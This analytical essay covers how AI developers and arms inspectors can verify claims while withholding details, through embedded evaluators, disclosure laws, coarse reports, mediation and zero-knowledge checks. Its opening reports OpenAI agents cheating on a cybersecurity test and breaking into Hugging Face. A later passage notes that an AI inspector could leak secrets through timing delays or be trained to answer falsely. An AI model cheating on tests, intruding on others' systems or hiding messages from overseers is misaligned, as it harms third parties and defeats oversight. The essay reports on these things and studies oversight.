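In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. The researchers reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret, but it could have refused to let outsiders study its records.

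The investigation was limited. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers first had two days on site and eventually got six. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The magazine is not neutral, because its parent company has sued OpenAI, but the researchers themselves described this weakness in the analysis.

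On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to place independent evaluators inside his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same and to give evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI said that outside groups could assess its models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). It did publish principles for assessors, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before anyone publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

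Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. They agreed to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

These promises are evidence against a general preference for ambiguity, though they also fit the companies' interests. Both had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and their own assurances had lost much of their credibility. California sued OpenAI in November, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company in that position can gain more from a credible outsider's report than from another statement of its own, especially if it hopes to avoid stricter laws.

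In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are supposed to see more than the public does and report their conclusions. This resembles the selective disclosure that armed forces practise, although its purpose is different.

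### What the evaluators have been allowed to see

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR had begun its work. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, adds that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they were worried about their trade secrets. Anthropic became more open to compromise as the talks went on.

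METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that included five passages Anthropic withheld from the published version. The public could therefore read an outside assessment of the withheld evidence without seeing the evidence itself.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their work ranges from checking whether training encourages models to deceive their developers to studying what happens inside a model. The terms vary a good deal between evaluators, even at the same company:

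| Evaluator and developer | What the developer can withhold | What the developer can keep out of the published report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Narrowly defined passages, though METR can publicly question their removal |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anything outside a narrow review | Anything, because SecureBio needs approval to publish |
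| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Information that would be technically difficult or risky to share, or that is valuable intellectual property | Confidential material, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Any access beyond what the two sides agreed | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results about internal-only models |

Developers can also restrict what evaluators learn from staff. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work.

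Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and welcomes the programme, but argues that it falls short of Altman's September pledge. Transluce also states, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, that its access is not "employee-like".

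The dismissal of three OpenAI employees in October may have discouraged others from talking to evaluators. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, but two of them believed it had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a copy of a CNBC article, quotes one of the two as saying that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators who depend on frank conversations will find them harder to get.

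In early December, Apollo and OpenAI argued in public about how much Apollo could examine. Alex Meinke, a senior researcher at Apollo, said OpenAI had reduced the scope of the audit to part of one model's training. Mark Chen replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, that the evaluators could study OpenAI's largest training run so far, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side has identified a specific request that OpenAI refused. Nightingale's researchers expect that Apollo will have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

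### Trade secrets or doubt about capabilities

Most of these restrictions are to be expected from a company that wants to protect its methods. Anthropic withholds its model architecture even from METR, and OpenAI can remove intellectual property from reports. An evaluator could respect both limits and still tell the public how capable or dangerous a model is.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the closest these agreements come to deliberate ambiguity about capabilities. It applies to Transluce even if a result reveals nothing about how OpenAI built the model. The hypothetical inspector described earlier, who reports only a single fact, would break this rule by stating what an internal-only model can do.

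OpenAI may have a commercial reason for the rule, such as wanting to announce its products itself. Transluce is also studying tests for deception and manipulation, so the rule may hide bad behaviour more often than strong capabilities. The secrecy is not complete, because the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. But that committee belongs to the organisation under review, and rivals and regulators will not see the findings it receives.

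The new terms are more open than the old ones in some respects. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) published extracts from its contracts with outside testers. Those contracts treated unreleased models, and anything a tester discovered by using them, as confidential, and required OpenAI's written approval before publication. Transluce now has editorial control over its report, apart from the redactions and the rule on internal-only models. It will also publish a list of the access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed to each request.

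OpenAI can decline to continue after the pilots end, which is six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo. OpenAI and Transluce intend to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. A developer that dislikes a report can choose a different evaluator next time, so an evaluator that hopes to return has some reason to be tactful.

Money and business ties can have the same effect. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Anthropic pays Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter against significant commercial ties of this kind.

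### When the law requires an answer

A company may be unwilling to disclose information alone but willing to do so if its competitors have to as well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer publishes details of its training. It loses 10 because a competitor copies them, but gains 5 in public trust. The competitor gains 8 from what it learns. Publishing alone would leave the developer 5 worse off, so it stays silent. If both have to publish, each loses 5 from its own disclosure but gains 8 from the other's, so both end up 3 better off than if neither had published.

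The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand information and to conduct its own evaluation of a model, if necessary by asking for access to the model's source code. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

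These powers remove much of a developer's ability to withhold information from the Commission, but the developer can still withhold it from competitors because officials must protect trade secrets. This suits a company that mainly worries about copying better than one that hopes to avoid regulation, because the regulator still gets the information. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so a developer may still be able to keep quiet about a model it uses only for its own research.

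California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must also publish their safety frameworks. They can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from published documents, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

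Both laws still depend heavily on developers to assess their own models. Illinois has added an audit requirement, which developers cannot decline as they could another voluntary pilot. How much an audit reveals will depend on what the auditor may examine. OpenAI and Apollo are already arguing about that, and no law settles it.

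## How verification can leave some uncertainty in place

A verifier can give a coarse report, which reveals only part of what the verifier learned. For example, an arms inspector can confirm that a country's stocks are below a limit without giving the amount, and an evaluator who sees an AI developer's secrets can publish only a conclusion. A government that rejects full disclosure might still accept a coarse report, which can sometimes protect more states than either silence or full disclosure.

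### A list that mixes armed and unarmed states

Consider again an attacker that would lose nine times as much by attacking an armed state as it would gain by attacking an unarmed one, so a 10 percent chance that its target is armed is just enough to stop it. If 5 of 100 similar-looking states are armed and the attacker can't tell which, it attacks all 100. If inspectors reveal which states are armed, it attacks only the other 95.

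Now suppose a verifier whom everyone trusts publishes a list of "possibly armed" states, made up of the 5 armed states and 45 unarmed ones chosen at random. Each state on the list has a 10 percent chance of being armed, so the attacker gains nothing on average by attacking it, and any small additional loss would deter the attack. The attacker knows that the 50 states left off the list are unarmed, and attacks them.

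| Unarmed states on the list | Chance that a listed state is armed | States attacked | Attacker's average gain per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full disclosure) | 100% | 95 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 20% | 75 | 0.75 |
| 45 | 10% | 50 | 0.50 |
| 95 (no information) | 5% | 100 | 0.50 |

The list can protect at most 50 states, because 5 armed states make up 10 percent of 50. With 8 armed states, it could protect 80. With 20, all 100 states would be protected without a list, and the verifier would do best to publish nothing.

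The attacker's reason for agreeing to this is less obvious, because its average gain is the same as with no information, and full disclosure would nearly double that gain. A risk-averse government might still agree because the list removes the risk of disaster. Without the list, the attacker wins 95 times and suffers 5 heavy losses, whereas with it the attacker wins 50 times and never meets an armed state.

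The verifier could also offer the attacker a little more by leaving another 5 unarmed states off the list. This would raise the attacker's average gain to 0.55, at the expense of those 5 states. The attacker therefore prefers a shorter list than the unarmed states do.

An attacker might even prefer the list to full disclosure if disclosure would lead more states to arm, as in Baliga and Sjöström's model. Under full disclosure, every unarmed state expects an attack. If more than 45 of them armed in response, fewer than 50 easy targets would remain. The list protects almost half of the unarmed states, so unarmed states have less reason to arm.

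The verifier may not need the attacker's agreement. The inspected states could let the verifier publish the list, and the attacker would gain nothing by ignoring it. The states would need the attacker's consent only if they wanted something in return, such as a promise to stop spying.

### Persuading someone who knows the method

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) sets out the theory behind such a list. In one example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as often as possible. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly.

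A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30 percent of cases. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three out of seven innocent ones. It incriminates 60 percent of all defendants, and half of those are guilty, so the judge convicts everyone it incriminates. The judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but still has no better option than to convict.

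A report that raises the judge's suspicion in some cases must lower it in others, so the average stays at 30 percent. Likewise, the list raises the estimated chance that a state has weapons to 10 percent for half of the states and lowers it to zero for the rest, so the average stays at 5 percent.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the best design for the persuader generally gives the other side just enough reason to do what the persuader wants. This makes the list fragile. An attacker that would lose eight times its possible gain, instead of nine, would hold back only if the chance that a listed state was armed were at least just over 11 percent, so it would attack all 50 listed states as well as the unlisted ones. A shorter list with 20 unarmed states would deter an attacker that stood to lose only slightly more than four times its gain, but it would leave 75 states exposed.

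The theory also assumes that the persuader cannot hide or distort a result once it is known. A prosecutor who could secretly discard a disappointing test result would be much less convincing. A verifier would likewise have to fix the rule for making the list before inspecting anyone, and outsiders would have to believe that the verifier had followed it.

### How a mediator can use doubt to prevent war

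A mediator can also help two sides reach a settlement by withholding some of what it knows. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, study a mediator that talks to each side privately and proposes a settlement but cannot enforce it.

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the prize is worth 100 and a war would destroy 20 of it. Each side has a 40 percent chance of being strong and is otherwise weak. If a strong side fights a weak one, the strong side can expect 60 and the weak side 20. Evenly matched sides can expect 40 each. A strong side that knows nothing about its opponent therefore expects 52 from war (60 percent of 60, plus 40 percent of 40), so it refuses an even split, which would give it only 50.

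The mediator asks each side how strong it is and then follows a rule that both sides know:

- If both claim to be weak, it proposes an even split.
- If only one claims to be strong, it proposes 60 for that side and 40 for the other three times out of four, and an even split the rest of the time.
- If both claim to be strong, it proposes an even split 37.5 percent of the time. Otherwise it walks away and they fight.

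A strong side that is offered 50 cannot tell whether its opponent is weak or strong. Under this rule both are equally likely, so fighting is also worth 50 on average, and the strong side can accept. If it knew its opponent was weak, it would fight, because fighting would then be worth 60.

The mediator walks away from some disputes to stop weak sides from claiming to be strong. In open talks, a weak side that admits its weakness to a strong opponent gets 40. With the mediator it gets 42.5 on average, so it has less reason to lie and the mediator can walk away less often. With these numbers, the chance of war is about 13 percent under the best open talks in which both sides are honest, and 10 percent with the mediator.

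Hörner and colleagues prove that such a mediator prevents as many wars as an arbitrator who could enforce a settlement. But the mediator must be neutral, keep secrets and be able to commit to walking away. If it always kept looking for a deal, mediation might work no better than direct talks. The information each side hides must also be about its strength. Other researchers have found that a mediator offers no advantage when each side hides only how much a war would cost it.

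Unlike a verifier, this mediator has to rely on what each side tells it. Inspectors who could measure both sides' strength and publish the results would prevent every war in this example, because both sides would know which settlements were better than fighting. But weak sides would get 46 on average under inspection and 47 under mediation, so a side that knew it was weak would prefer the mediator.

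### When peacemaking encourages arming

The example so far treats each side's strength as fixed. In *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019) add an earlier stage in which each side secretly decides whether to arm. The prospect of fighting another strong side discourages arming, so an institution that prevents such wars can make arming more attractive.

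Suppose becoming strong costs 6 in the same example. The paper's formulas give the first three rows of this table. The last row extends the example, because Meirowitz and colleagues leave the effects of inspections and spying to later research.

| | Chance that each side arms | Chance of war | Average result for each side after paying for arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 40% | 16% | 46.0 |
| Open talks that settle one in ten disputes between strong sides | 44% | 18% | 45.6 |
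| The best confidential mediation | 36% | 11% | 46.7 |
| Inspectors reveal both sides' strength | 100% | 0% | 44.0 |

Open talks prevent some wars between strong sides, which makes being strong more worthwhile. More sides then arm, and the extra disputes between strong sides lead to more wars than the talks prevent.

This objection does not apply to the confidential mediator, who improves the result for weak sides without giving strong sides more than they could expect from fighting. Fewer sides therefore arm. Because strong opponents are now rarer, a weak side has more to gain by pretending to be strong. The mediator has to walk away more often as a result, which makes the chance of war slightly higher than the earlier 10 percent.

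Full inspection would end war in this example but leave both sides worse off than no talks at all. A strong side would get 10 more than a weak one against any opponent, which is more than the cost of arming, so both would arm and neither would end up stronger than the other. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a small risk of war can do less harm than the arms race that would come with removing it.

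### Checking a warhead without learning its design

The verifier who makes the list has to know which states are armed. A state that fears leaks may want to limit what the verifier learns as well as what the verifier publishes. One way is to limit the inspectors' instruments. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Open Skies Treaty, whose members fly over each other's territory with agreed sensors of limited resolution. The observed country can inspect the aircraft before it takes off or supply its own.

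Nuclear warheads are harder to verify. Inspectors who want to confirm that a country is dismantling real warheads have to tell them from fakes, but the country will not show anyone the design. An older solution is an "information barrier", a machine that measures the warhead and shows only a green or red light. The country has to trust that the machine will not leak the measurements, and the inspectors have to trust that the country has not tampered with the machine.

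*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) trace the idea to work by the computer scientists Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff in the 1980s.

Glaser and colleagues use marbles to show how verification can leave some uncertainty in place. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, picking a large random number for each pair and putting that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles in them to check that she has been honest. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in those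 two buckets. If each bag held 37 marbles and each bucket already held 4,112, he finds 4,149 in both, which shows him that the bags held the same number but not that the number was 37.

Alice could cheat by preparing one unequal pair that cancels out a difference between the bags. This works only if Bob leaves that pair until last, a chance of one in ten. If they repeat the procedure twice more, her chance of succeeding all three times falls to one in a thousand.

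To check a warhead, inspectors would send neutrons through it and through a reference warhead. Matching detectors behind the two would start at the same random number, and each would return to 0 after reaching a maximum count. In the simulated version the maximum is 7, so a detector that starts at 5 and records 4 more ends at 1. An inspector who does not know the starting number learns nothing from the 1. But if the two warheads are identical, matching detectors will finish on the same number, apart from small random differences. In computer simulations, this comparison exposed the removal of 800 grams of plutonium.

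*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, published in *Nature* in 2014, developed the idea with further calculations. In a later experiment, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues used detectors with no electronics to confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition.

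Another experiment, described in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, uses a filter to hide the object's properties. Inspectors can still estimate the combined mass of the object and filter, which gives them an upper limit on the object's mass. By the paper's calculations, a filter containing 1 to 2 kg of weapons-grade plutonium would make this limit too high to be useful.

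More recently, in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) demonstrated an imaging system that correctly distinguished matching from non-matching objects. They want to make such measurements ready for future treaties and acceptable in nuclear facilities. Beyond the equipment, a working inspection needs a reference warhead that everyone accepts as genuine. If the owner supplied a fake reference and an identical fake for inspection, the two would match.

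Inspectors would not need a reference if they checked only agreed properties, such as whether an object contains at least a certain amount of plutonium. But Glaser and colleagues point out that the owner then knows exactly how much plutonium it can remove without failing the test.

These techniques keep a warhead's design secret, but not whether a state is armed. A state could also hide the size of its arsenal by using a sealed electronic inventory. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a "passport" for each warhead, a chain of coded records that commit the owner to facts about the warhead without revealing them. The owner could later prove that the records complied with a treaty, and open selected ones if challenged. In principle, it could also prove that its total was below a limit without giving the total. But this proof would cover only warheads in the inventory,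 so inspectors would still have to look for any that were left out.

### Checks on AI that return a single answer

An AI developer could prove in a similar way that a training run stayed under an agreed limit. It would first publish a digital fingerprint of its records of the run, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the records. A secure computer would then repeat randomly chosen parts of the run and report only whether the run had stayed under the limit. If the developer had falsified 50 of 1,000 parts of the records and the computer repeated 60 parts, it would have less than a 5 percent chance of missing every false one.

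This only partly resembles the warhead check. Like an information barrier, the computer must hide the secrets it handles, here the developer's code and data, so the developer still has to worry about leaks and its rival about tampering.

Some Nvidia chips already have a protected area that, according to Scher and Thiergart, could run only code approved by both sides, without showing either side the other's data. It could also check that the model being tested is the one the developer uses. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart doubted that these chips could resist a well-funded government, but they thought that in under two years researchers could design and test a separate security processor to fit beside existing chips. One version would sit in an enclosure that destroyed the chip if anyone tampered with it.

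Baker and colleagues also thought the technology was not ready in 2025, and recommended pilot projects and deliberate attempts to defeat the equipment. The warhead techniques have at least produced laboratory results, but much of the case for confidential AI checks rests on designs.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest using an AI system as the inspector, provided both sides trust it. It could read a developer's code and test results on a sealed computer and answer one agreed yes-or-no question. The two sides would then erase it so that it could not pass on a secret training method, which a human inspector would remember. The answer would reveal very little, however much the AI had read, as long as both sides fixed in advance when it would appear. Otherwise the AI could use a delay to send a hidden message.

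Finding an AI that both sides trust would be difficult. If one side trained it, the other would worry that it had learned to give false answers in certain circumstances. The inspected developer might plant text in its files to mislead the AI. Nobody could question the AI afterwards about a surprising answer, because it would no longer exist. Its judgement might also be as poor as that of the AI agents that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. An AI inspector would be more useful for narrow questions that people can test in advance, such as whether a set of records is complete, than for broad ones about how dangerous a model is.

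### What coarse reports can still give away

Several coarse reports together may reveal what each was meant to hide. A rival that could repeatedly ask whether an arsenal was below a limit the rival chose would soon know the arsenal's size, since seven yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any whole number from 1 to 128.

The list of possibly armed states has the same weakness. Suppose the verifier drew a new set of 45 unarmed states each year. After three years, only about 10 unarmed states would have appeared on all three lists, along with the 5 armed ones. The attacker would know that the other 85 were unarmed. The verifier should therefore keep the same list for as long as nobody's weapons change. If one more state armed, the verifier would have to add it together with about nine unarmed states, because a state added alone would obviously be armed.

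States can also undermine a coarse report by revealing more than it does, much as strong states in Sobel's arms race chose to disclose rather than stay silent. Here a single disclosure is enough, because the list has only just enough armed states to deter an attack. If one of the five armed states proved separately that it had weapons, only 4 of the remaining 49 listed states, about 8 percent, would be armed, so the original attacker would attack all 49. The scheme works only if armed states cannot prove what they have or have their own reasons to stay quiet.

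Refusing verification also reveals something, because if a state can easily get a certificate showing only that it is below the limit, others will suspect a state without one of being above it. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and that inspectors could presume the state was hiding a more serious one. That helps to enforce a limit, but it leaves states no neutral way to decline.

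Even a certificate that works exactly as planned removes all doubt about whether the limit has been exceeded. In the earlier example, the attacker considering a disarming strike knew of ten launchers and worried about an eleventh. A certificate that the target had no more than ten would end that worry, while a limit of 15 would preserve it but allow the target to build several more launchers. In AI, proof that no training run had exceeded a limit on computing power would remove a rival's fear of a much larger secret model, but the rival would still be unsure how well the developer had used the computing power below the limit.

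A state that wants to deter attack would prefer to certify a minimum, such as at least ten launchers, without revealing how many more it has. A rival that fears a build-up wants the state to certify a maximum. If the state certified both, the exact number would be uncertain only within that range, so the two sides would have to bargain over how wide the range should be.

### Trusting the verifier

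Coarse reports require more trust than full disclosure because outsiders see less of the evidence. A list deters an attacker only if the attacker believes that the five armed states are on it. If the attacker thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the verifier chose the names without regard to who was armed, a listed state's chance of having weapons falls from 10 to 9.5 percent, and the attacker attacks. A shorter list of 25 states would keep deterring this attacker until it thought there was about a two-thirds chance that the verifier had chosen the names that way.

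Inspected states have to trust the verifier to keep secret whatever it does not publish. After the United States used UN inspections to spy on Iraq, few governments in a similar position would rely on a promise of confidentiality. The warhead techniques are attractive because they require less of this trust. The inspectors never record the design, and Glaser and colleagues' approach would let them examine all the data the detectors produce.

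Rivals could also build the equipment together. American and Soviet scientists worked together on nuclear verification during the Cold War, and Bucknall and colleagues conclude that AI verification is one of the more suitable subjects for joint research between rivals today. They warn that such cooperation can expose sensitive information and let one side hide weaknesses in shared systems. Each government would want to take the finished equipment apart before relying on it. But the two sides could begin the research without first agreeing on limits or revealing how capable their AI is.
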